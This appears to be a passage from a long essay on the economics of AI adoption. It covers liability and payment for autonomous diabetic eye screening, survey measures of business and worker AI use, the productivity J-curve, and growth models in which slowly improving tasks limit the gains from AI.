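Laws and insurance rules generally still require a doctor to answer for an AI's reading of a medical scan. Eye screening for people with diabetes is an exception. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first AI system in any medical specialty to diagnose patients without a doctor reviewing the images. As in the Thai clinics that used Google's system, staff photograph the patient's eye and the software decides who needs to see a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, in a trial with 900 participants it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

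Blame is a serious problem for a family doctor who uses such a system. Suppose 100 of a group of 1,000 patients have the disease. More than half of people with diabetes miss the recommended yearly eye exam, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, so under the old routine at least 50 of the 100 would go undetected. If the clinic scanned everyone, the software would miss about 13. Patients would be much better off, but the doctor might not be, because few people would blame a doctor whose patient never turned up for an eye appointment, while those 13 patients would have a report from the doctor's own clinic saying their eyes were fine. Family doctors generally can't check the pictures themselves.

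The maker dealt with this by accepting liability for the software's diagnoses in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This makes economic sense because only the maker can both reduce the errors and spread their cost over every clinic that uses the system. A patient may still be able to sue the clinic, but the contract helps settle who ends up paying.

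Clinics also needed somebody to pay for the scans. American insurers pay by procedure code, and a code for automated eye diagnosis came into force in January 2021. Medicare normally sets prices by adding up staff time and equipment, which left out most of the software's cost, so at first it let its regional contractors set the price. Several paid $54.51, while the one covering Kentucky and Ohio paid less, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology criticized in *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*. Medicare then set a national rate of about $45 for 2022, which the software's maker, Digital Diagnostics, celebrated as a historic decision. Private insurers paid more, with a median of $127.81 in one large insurer's contracts in California and New York.

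Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that price in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. They searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes that apply only to medical AI. They found 15,097 claims for eye diagnosis, the second most used of the 16 AI procedures they identified. Only four of the 16 had more than 1,000 claims. They estimate that their database covers about 40% of American claims, which would put the national total at roughly 38,000 scans in two and a half years. About 40 million Americans with diabetes need an eye exam every year. The database mostly covers people under 65, so the true total may be somewhat higher, but it would still be a tiny share of the exams needed.

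Patient records show a similar pattern. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that 0.09% of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organisations had received an AI eye scan. Use hardly changed in these records, from 58 scans per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, whereas Wu and colleagues described exponential growth. Their claims data may include clinics outside these organisations. Over the same two years, the organisations nearly tripled their use of older remote screening, in which a person reads the photographs. They were evidently willing to photograph eyes outside a specialist's office, but still mostly chose a human reader.

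Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked 21 AI services in a national sample of claims and found that the number of patients rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. More than 200,000 healthcare organisations had agreed a price with an insurer for at least one of these services, and the eye code was arguably the most widely covered. Yet only about 1,000 clinicians or organisations in the sample billed for any of them in a typical month in late 2025. Pajerowski's employer, Serif Health, sells price data, and a listed price doesn't mean the clinic offers the service. Still, the lack of a billing route no longer explains much of the low use.

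A payment code and the maker's acceptance of liability therefore weren't enough. One likely reason is that the clinic still gets too little of the benefit. Suppose a practice has 300 patients with diabetes and scans half of them each year. At $45 a scan it takes in $6,750, which has to cover a camera, the software and a nurse's time. At $128 it takes in $19,200, which may be enough. The patient keeps their sight, and whoever insures them years later avoids the cost of treating blindness, but neither pays the clinic for these benefits. A large hospital group can spread the cost of the camera over more patients, and if it also insures them, it keeps some of the later saving.

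An AI service that looks for signs of a weak heart in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, got its billing code only in January 2023. By the end of that year, it ranked second among AI services in Medicare by total use since 2018, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. It was ahead of AI eye diagnosis, which had had a code for two years longer. Clinics already record electrocardiograms, so they probably needed no new equipment and little change to their routine.

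Outside medicine, few rules settle who answers for an AI agent that acts on its own. Peck quotes Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, as saying in November 2026 that companies that think they could be liable later are "just stopping the activity". Hornby gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows why a company would stop. Suppose a bank earns 20 cents on each purchase that a customer's AI agent makes, and one purchase in 1,000 is a $300 mistake. If the bank has to refund every mistake, refunds average 30 cents per purchase and it loses money. If it can pass half the cost to the software company, it pays 15 cents and makes a profit. A bank that doesn't know which of these will apply has good reason to wait until a court has ruled in another company's case.

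### Changing the deal

The bank's problem would nearly disappear if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes, since even full liability would then cost the bank only 3 cents a purchase. Better capability helps more with blame than with control or gain. But the bank would have to know that the error rate had fallen, and someone would still have to bear the large, rare losses. In Sialkot, a die that saved twice as much leather would have doubled the owner's gain and left the cutters just as badly off. Only a die that was also faster would have persuaded them.

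Changing the pay scheme can be cheap. The bonuses in Sialkot came to $270 per firm, less than the $413 that the median firm stood to save every month, and the firms that responded did so within six months. This kind of friction is much quicker to remove than the shafts in a factory because no machinery has to change. But owners had not tried changing pay on their own in the previous 15 months. Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* quotes one of the researchers, Amit Khandelwal, as saying that firms may have to give workers a share of the benefits to get truthful answers about new technology. Office workers can hide the benefits even more easily than the cutters could, since they can use an AI tool and not mention the time it saves.

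Workers can gain from AI in ways other than money. In October 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported on a study of two very similar divisions of a law firm that had the same AI drafting tool. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. The other asked which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do instead, then gave them training and time each week to experiment. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more, and began to use it for legal research and case analysis. The researchers did not assign the managers at random, and training alone could explain much of the gap. Still, paralegals in the second division got something out of the tool for themselves, while those in the first described feeling like cogs in a machine.

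Contracts can assign liability to whoever is best able to prevent mistakes, as when the maker of the eye software accepted liability for its product. This works only if the company can pay when something goes wrong, so a promise from a start-up with a year's cash may not reassure a hospital. The company must also be able to control how customers use the product. A maker can specify the camera and the type of patient for an eye scan, but it is much harder to predict what a general-purpose agent will do with a customer's email account. Software companies can therefore accept liability more easily for narrow products than for general ones.

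Insurance helps when nobody in the chain can absorb a large loss. If a mistake costs $50,000 and happens once in 100,000 transactions, the expected cost is 50 cents per transaction. A firm with 1,000 transactions a year has about a 1% chance of a loss that might ruin it, and would pay an insurer 70 cents per transaction to remove that risk. The insurer needs data on past losses to set that price, and those losses may be a poor guide to a new model's. It also relies on its customers not all having losses at once. Thousands of firms that use the same model could make the same mistake on the same day, which may be one reason some malpractice insurers exclude AI altogether.

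All of these remedies require renegotiating an existing arrangement. New firms can avoid this by writing different contracts from the start, but established firms have to persuade people who are doing well under the old terms. In Sialkot, one cutter turned down a bonus of a month's pay because, he told the researchers, the owner would never pay him for the extra panels and the bonus was "not worth all the tensions in future".

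## Adoption, depth of use and output

News reports often confuse how many firms or people use AI with how much of their work it does and how much more they produce as a result. Almost any survey would count a bank as an adopter if hundreds of its employees used a chatbot to draft letters, even if the bank wouldn't let AI agents spend customers' money until a court had settled who was liable. In 2026 the number of users was large and growing, but AI did only a small share of most users' work, and the gain in output was too small for most firms to notice. Spending on AI, meanwhile, grew faster than most forecasters had expected, which is evidence against the view that frictions slow everything down.

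### Counting the users

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has been asking businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share who said yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 it jumped to about 18% because the Bureau had changed the question from asking about AI in "producing goods or services" to asking about AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts could correctly have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

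The old wording misled people in another way. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures that seemed to show large companies giving up on AI. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes under the old wording in September 2025. Under the new wording, about 30% said yes in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The new-wording figures, which are comparable, show a rise of about a third in eight months. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have more than tripled in 13 months.

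*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, puts the share of businesses of all sizes using AI at 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% around the start of October 2026, both under the broader question. If the share follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% at that pace, half of American businesses will use AI by about the end of 2028. The October figure may be the last that is comparable with earlier ones. Since 19 October, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. Owners who use a chatbot for invoices might not think of it as superintelligence, though the old name should reduce the confusion.

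Official surveys elsewhere give similar figures. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, put the share of firms using AI at about 20% in 2025, up from about 14% a year earlier.

Executives report much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey conducted with central banks, found that 69% of firms used AI. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Part of the gap comes from firm size, because the Census figure counts a three-person plumbing business as much as a supermarket chain, and most businesses are tiny. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, the Census figure for late 2025 and early 2026 rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. That is still less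 than half the executives' figure. The Census question also covers only the last two weeks, and the person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues use. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 45% of those with jobs used AI for work at least once a month.

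| Who answered | When | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Kent Applied) | November 2025 | Any business function, last two weeks | 17.3% |
| US businesses (Kent Applied) | Early October 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| US businesses with 250 or more staff (Willison) | October 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 40.7% |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firm currently uses AI | 69% |
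| US workers (Lazer and colleagues) | Summer 2026 | Uses AI for own work at least monthly | 45% |

None of these figures is wrong, and a forecaster who needs one number for "adoption" could defend anything from 25% to 69%. The Census series is the most useful for tracking growth, as long as the survey's wording doesn't change. The worker figure is probably the closest to what a forecast needs for the level of adoption, since people rather than firms do the tasks.

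### What the non-users say

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues at the Census Bureau and elsewhere, reported that the most common reason firms gave for not adopting AI was that it did not apply to their business. Those answers date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools could do much less, but many firms still seem to think so. In the executives' survey, 69% of firms used AI and only 75% expected to use it within the next three years. If all current users expect to continue, about four in five non-users don't expect to adopt AI in that time.

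A firm that says AI "doesn't apply to us" may be right, or it may not know what AI could do for it, and these cases belong in different parts of a forecast. A barber may be right that AI can't do much for him, in which case his output isn't exposed to AI and belongs in the first factor of the three-factor formula. A small builder who says the same may not know that AI could draft his quotes and chase late payments. His work is exposed but he hasn't adopted AI, so he belongs in the second factor. Firms' answers don't separate these cases, but workers' behaviour helps a little. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked a nationally representative survey of American workers to detailed lists of occupations and tasks. People used generative AI in a wide range of jobs, but in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers did. If one accounts clerk uses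 it to reconcile invoices and a clerk at another firm doesn't, the task can't be what stops the second clerk, so some of the variation must come from the worker or the employer.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that ChatGPT could plausibly help. Workers saw a lot of potential in it but often held back because their employers restricted it or because they needed training first. Telling workers what experts thought of ChatGPT's usefulness changed their beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they used it. This suggests ignorance wasn't the main obstacle, much as in rural Kenya, where most households knew about chlorine but few used it.

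The reasons non-users give are still weak evidence, because people who have never tried a tool are poor judges of what would change their minds, and "it doesn't apply" is an easy answer to choose.

### A few people save most of the hours

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Economists who discussed AI with Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November used almost the same phrase, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). In the four-country survey, more than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but on average they spent an hour and a half a week on it.

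Use is very uneven, which the averages don't show. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. A third of workers said it saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said it saved them eight or more. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

These shares imply a minimum average saving. If the heavy users save only 8 hours each and the other 24% save only one, the average over all workers is 0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours a week, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The average reported saving must be higher, because some people in each group report more than the minimum. But people probably overestimate how much time they save. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

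The typical worker, by contrast, saves nothing or nearly nothing. This matters for the middle factor of the three-factor formula, the share of exposed *tasks* where AI is in use, because forecasters are tempted to use the share of *people* who use AI instead. Suppose 20% of output is exposed, 45% of workers use AI and it cuts the cost of a task by 30%. The product is a gain of 2.7%. If those workers use AI for only a third of their exposed tasks, the middle factor is 15% and the gain is 0.9%. Counting licences has the same problem, since some firms in Microsoft's Copilot trial hardly used theirs.

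A task's exposure to AI doesn't reliably predict how deeply people use AI for it either. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in adoption, but far from all of it.

It is unclear whether heavy users save more time because they have habits and permissions that others lack, or because their jobs suit AI better. If the first explanation is right, the other 91% could also save 8 hours a week once they have the same habits and permissions. But time savings in the survey rise steeply with education, income and seniority, and vary a lot between industries. A senior analyst who writes and codes all day can hand more work to AI than a nurse can. Both explanations are probably true, in which case the potential savings across the whole workforce are higher than the current average but lower than what heavy users save now.

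### Saved time and paid time

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard studied where the time saved by chatbots goes. They linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to payroll records, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the tools arrived. Users saved about 2.8% of their working hours, according to Sumi's summary in *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work* (2026). Their earnings and recorded hours didn't change significantly in any of the occupations studied.

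The economists estimated that between 3% and 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. On a saving of 2.8%, that is a raise of 0.08% to 0.2%, or about $50 to $120 a year on a salary of $60,000. A study of this size could not distinguish such a raise from zero. But the estimates were precise enough to rule out earnings effects larger than 1%, so workers did not receive the full 2.8%.

The study shows that time saved on a task can leave a worker's pay or contracted hours unchanged, even in a country with excellent records and high adoption. It doesn't show that chatbots had no effect on output, because payroll records cover pay and hours but not what people produce. An employee who saves an hour may use it for more work, better work or a longer break, and none of these need change their pay for years. The evidence also ends in 2024, before AI agents were common.

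### What executives see

In the four-country survey, 89% of respondents said AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had made no difference to employment. The Census Bureau found a similar pattern for employment between November 2025 and February 2026, when 95.7% of respondents reported no effect on their headcount over six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

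Executives can't see small effects, though. If labour is about 60% of a firm's costs and AI saves 2.4% of working time, all of which goes into equally useful work, output rises by about 1.4%. A price rise or a lost customer can easily change sales per employee by more than that in a year. So the answers of the 89% are good evidence that AI had not transformed their firms, but they do little to rule out a smaller effect.

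The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%, so about half of the gain would come from producing the same with fewer people. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, while employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives may well know more about next year's budget, but they also reported almost no gain from AI over the last three years, and the 1.4% forecast amounts to less than half a percentage point a year. A gain of that size would be a real improvement for economies where productivity has been growing slowly, but far from a takeoff.

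Some of the gains AI brings to individual tasks are lost inside the firm before they reach its results. Chen and Stratton traced the bottleneck in code review using 300 million records of work events, including code changes, task lists and calendars, and compared earlier adopters of AI coding tools with later ones. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes had to go back for revision. Reviewers therefore had more code to check, and the extra code was in worse shape. Software firms have as much AI experience as any, so firms new to AI are unlikely to avoid the problem.

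### Anthropic's interviews with 58 customers

Surveys of this kind can't show which uses are worthwhile. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (late November 2026), Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory held 66 anonymous, face-to-face interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. They catalogued nearly 300 uses of AI at firms ranging from start-ups to trucking companies, hedge funds and publishers. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), they chose the firms for variety rather than to represent the economy.

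AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) reports, using figures from the news site The Decoder, that about 55% of the customers' AI uses produced more output or better quality and about 19% had no business value. Uses that mainly cut costs were a minority and presumably make up much of the rest. About half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products or created new ones. Few of the firms had laid off US staff because of AI, but most said they were hiring less, and many had cut back on contractors, especially offshore.

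These companies pay for Claude, so they were more likely than others to have found something useful to do with it. People asked about AI at their firm are also more likely to recall the projects that worked. Both biases should lower the share of uses reported as worth nothing to the business, yet it was still 19%. In about a quarter of those cases, reviewing the output used up the time that AI saved.

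Review also led the list of obstacles, with 49 mentions of too much AI output to check. Employee resistance had 43 mentions, the need for expert review and testing 42, sceptical customers 13 and regulation 4. Regulation may matter more than its count suggests, because the list covers only actual deployments. A hospital whose insurer forbids AI diagnosis would not appear in it. The counts reflect what slows adopters down, and the prominence of checking agrees with *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that human attention had become the bottleneck at the AI company.

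The most valuable uses tended to involve the most reorganisation. Some firms gave one employee a whole workflow that several people used to share, and others moved staff to tasks that AI could not do, such as reviewing code or judging a sales prospect. Presentation helpers and quick data queries, which fit into existing routines, tended to be worth little. "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work," said an operations director at a hotel services company. The link between reorganisation and value fits the factory and telephone cases, but interviews can't establish which came first. Firms that already find AI very useful for something have more reason to reorganise around it.

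Projects typically failed in two ways. Those that managers imposed could end up unused, like the automations at one law firm that interviewees called zombies. Tools that employees built for themselves could become a burden to maintain. One team replaced a $10,000-a-year product with its own deal tracker. If the tracker needs an hour of upkeep a week from someone who costs $60 an hour, maintenance uses up about $3,100 of the annual saving. Of about 100 home-made programs that the researchers could classify, 80% automated manual work and only 20% replaced other software, so most of the gain didn't come from cancelled subscriptions.

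### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a more hopeful explanation for the missing output. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to invest in new workflows, training and data. Statisticians can't see much of this investment, so they understate productivity while firms are making it and overstate productivity when it pays off. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

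An insurer might have 100 staff who normally produce $10 million of claims services a year. This year it takes ten of them off claims to redesign the process. It produces $9 million with the same 100 people, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 work on claims again, the new process makes each of them 5% more productive, and output is $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 17%. Both figures are misleading. In the first year the staff were as productive as ever, because they also produced a new process that cost about $1 million. In the second, the extra $0.5 million above the usual $10 million came from that process, an asset that the company had paid for but the statisticians hadn't counted.

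For a whole economy the error in measured productivity growth is approximately

measured growth − true growth ≈ (share of income earned by the hidden assets × growth of those assets) − (hidden investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

When a technology is new, firms have few hidden assets but their hidden investment grows very fast, so measured growth is too low. If hidden investment is 1% of output and doubles in a year, the error is about one percentage point. Once the investment levels off, it no longer lowers measured growth. If the accumulated assets then earn 3% of income and are still growing by 10% a year, measured growth is too high by 0.3 points.

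Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this to earlier waves of computing. They estimated that, counting the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. Nobody records this investment, so they inferred its size partly from how much more investors paid for companies that spent heavily on technology. If investors overvalued technology companies, the estimate is too high.

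National accounts can also understate the output of firms that use AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* that firms now rent much of their AI through cloud subscriptions, which statisticians record as a running expense, whereas they record a purchased program as an investment. Statisticians subtract running expenses when they calculate a firm's contribution to GDP. A company that spends $1 million on subscriptions while its staff learn to use them therefore looks $1 million less productive than one that bought the software outright.

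The J-curve is a problematic defence of AI because people can interpret any disappointing result as the early dip before later gains. The same result could equally mean that firms are spending money on something that will never pay off. Researchers can tell which only by following adopters long enough to see whether the gains arrive.

### A test in American factories

Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied industrial AI in US manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using data they collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. The data predate today's chatbots and cover AI such as software that inspects parts or predicts when a machine will fail.

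Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first, by about 1.3 percentage points in a plain comparison. Better-run firms are more likely to adopt, which hides some of the damage, and correcting for this gave a far larger estimated loss, as much as about 60 points. It is hard to believe that a typical factory lost more than half of its productivity. Such corrections rely on firms that adopted because of some outside circumstance, and those may have been the least prepared. The finding that productivity fell is more reliable than the estimate of how much. Adopters also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, as one would expect of factories that were rearranging production.

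The later rise in the J-curve also appeared. Firms that had adopted before 2017 grew faster over time than others. But this holds only for firms that survived, and leaving out those that failed, some perhaps because of the dip, makes the technology look better than it is.

The losses were concentrated in older businesses. Among older factories, about a third of the loss came from dropping structured management practices, such as tracking production targets and reviewing them regularly. This fits badly with the J-curve model, in which productivity only appears to fall because the firm is building something valuable that isn't measured. A factory that stops tracking its targets has lost something valuable. The study is good evidence that productivity falls and then rises for many adopters, but weaker evidence that the fall is mostly a measurement problem. American hospitals had a similar experience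 with electronic records.

The Census surveys suggest that most American businesses now using AI started within the last two years or so. If their dip lasts about as long as it did for the factories and hospitals, measured gains from chatbots and agents should arrive between about 2027 and 2030. If the figures for the firms that started first are still flat then, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation for the missing gains.

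National figures already show some software-driven growth, but it is concentrated. Bontadini and colleagues attribute roughly half of US labour productivity growth, and half of its acceleration since 2017, to the production and use of software. Industries that produce software make up only about 6% of the economy outside farming, but they contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Most of this growth is unrelated to generative AI, since the acceleration began years before ChatGPT. A few firms also make most of the investment in AI models, so economy-wide averages may largely reflect those firms' activity.

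### Revenue that outran the forecasts

AI spending has grown quickly despite adoption frictions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts were more accurate but still too cautious.

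Revenue is better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because customers had to pay. A firm that keeps renewing a large AI contract probably gets something for it. Revenue grew while most of the frictions described above were still in place, which suggests that a minority of users can use AI heavily while everyone else waits for training, a redesigned workflow or permission. The uneven hours in the survey by Lazer and colleagues also suggest this. If 9% of workers account for most of the hours saved, a vendor can multiply its sales by selling more to them, without any new firms adopting.

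Yet $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, which is around $120 trillion. If customers get $3 of value for each dollar they spend, the gross gain is $300 billion, or 0.25% of world output, spread over several years and many countries. Statisticians would struggle to detect a gain of that size, because measured productivity varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Fast-growing revenue is therefore compatible with flat productivity figures, and will remain so for a while. If revenue reached $1 trillion a year at the same ratio, the gain would be 2.5% of output, which would be easy to detect.

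The ratio of three to one is a guess, and it could be lower. Part of the money comes from consumers, whose time savings at home don't count as output. Peck also reports that many businesses have bought AI tools without working out what to do with them. Some of those businesses are counting on the later productivity gains in the second half of the J-curve, and those that don't get them will stop renewing.

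## Growth models in which the slowest task sets the limit

Several growth economists think output might rise only modestly even if AI becomes extremely good and AI companies sell ten times as much as they do now, because production takes many different tasks and the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, compares AI with computing. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year, its average since 1870. Computers may have kept growth from slowing, but enormous progress at one kind of task evidently need not speed up the whole economy.

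### From O-rings to automation

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had damaged its O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed its joints. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to illustrate production in which a mistake at any one of many tasks can ruin the product. Leaving machinery aside, his formula is

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

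where B is what the firm would produce if nobody made mistakes. Each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, after a worker has done that task. If ten workers each have a *q* of 0.95, output is 60% of the maximum. At 0.99 it is 90%, so a four-point improvement in everybody's skill raises output by half. The firm can't make up for a bad chef by hiring two of them.

Kremer, who later worked on the Kenyan chlorine study, wanted to explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries. His formula also applies to automation. If machines did nine of the ten tasks perfectly, output would rise from 60% to 95% of the maximum, and any further gain would have to come from the remaining worker making fewer mistakes.

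Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that workers can spend the time a machine saves them on their other tasks. In a simple example, a worker has four tasks and an eight-hour day, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 1, half as good as the worker, the worker has 2⅔ hours for each of the other three, and output rises to about 19. A second machine of the same quality would bring output back to 16. Whether a task is worth automating therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated.

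In Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. Similarly, AT&T gained little from automating telephone switching without also automating billing. Partial automation can raise workers' income because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

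This depends on how closely real jobs follow the formula. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that most do, since nobody wants a cook who follows only most of a recipe. But a clerk who answers nine letters well and one badly is still useful. The order of the tasks matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that people tend to give AI several neighbouring steps at once, and use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered among others. Yet a job where those steps are adjacent and a job where they are scattered would get the same exposure score if both had the same number of them.

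### An elasticity below 1

In Kremer's formula output has a ceiling because no task can go better than perfectly. Quantity has no such ceiling, since AI could write a million letters as easily as one. To describe an economy that still runs into a limit, economists use the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With many tasks, total output Y is

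Y = (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Each Y₁, Y₂ and so on is the amount of one task, and each α is its weight. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so a task's term shrinks as people do more of it. At σ = 0.5, r is −1. For an insurer with two equally weighted tasks, reading claims and inspecting damaged houses, the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If the insurer does 100 units of each task, output is 100. Reading twice as many claims raises output to 133. Even reading infinitely many would raise it only to 200, because someone still has to inspect the houses. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, and the ones that stay scarce are called *weak links*.

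Manuelli and Seshadri's estimate of 5.5, far above 1, was for substitution between tractors and horses, which are two ways of ploughing a field. Here σ measures substitution between different tasks, such as ploughing and harvesting, and a farm needs both.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. No one has measured it directly, so they rely on estimates for capital and labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These should be too high for tasks, because they also capture firms switching a task from workers to machines. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it. But the share rose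 in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper fast, probably because firms were finding new tasks for them. The evidence makes a σ below 1 plausible but doesn't determine its value.

### What infinite productivity would add

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI did some group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Call the group's share of all costs *s*. In a competitive economy, the group's terms then make up a share *s* of the sum inside the brackets, and all other tasks make up 1 − *s*. When the group's output becomes infinite, its terms fall to zero because r is negative. Only the other terms remain, so

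(new Y)^r = (1 − s) × (old Y)^r

Taking both sides to the power 1/r gives

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinite software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Jones uses this figure in talks, but his simulations use σ = 0.3, which would give a gain of only 0.9%.

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19, though their March 2026 draft gives an 18% gain. Conversable Economist also reports a 19% gain, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with σ = 0.2. With σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

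If AI doubled the output of the tasks in that third of the economy, total output would rise by 14%, which is most of the 19% gain from infinite productivity. A tenfold increase would bring nearly all of the 19%. Beyond that, better AI adds almost nothing unless it can do more tasks. For small improvements, the value of σ hardly matters. A 10% increase in the output of the same tasks raises total output by 3.0% if σ is 0.3 and by 3.2% if it is 0.75.

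### Where the freed workers go

In the 19% calculation, the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they and the equipment they used move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1/(1 − *s*) times as many inputs, and total output rises by the same factor again. For a third of the economy that is 1.5, so the gain becomes 1.19 × 1.5 = 1.78. The general formula is

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

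Setting σ = 0 in this formula gives the earlier estimate that radiologists could handle 1.6 times as many cases if software did all the reading.

| σ | Software (2%), nobody moves | Software (2%), everybody moves | A third of the economy, nobody moves | A third of the economy, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 5% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
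| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

The harder it is to replace one task with another, the more of the gain depends on people moving, and at σ = 0.1 almost all of it does. The difference is even larger if AI takes over 95% of the economy. In that case, at σ = 0.3, output would be 3.6 times as high if nobody moved and 72 times as high if everybody did.

The 78% figure is generous because it assumes that the freed workers bring equipment with them. If they move without it, the number of workers on the remaining human tasks still doubles, but output rises by only about 48%. The figure also assumes that a former claims clerk is as productive in the new job as in the old one, which may be true after a few years of training but won't be in the first month.

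Other models offer a choice about whether workers freed by automation move to other tasks. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, they all move without difficulty by default, and in an alternative setting none of them move. Neither extreme is realistic, and the Danish studies of chatbots don't help choose between them because they don't show how workers used the time they saved.

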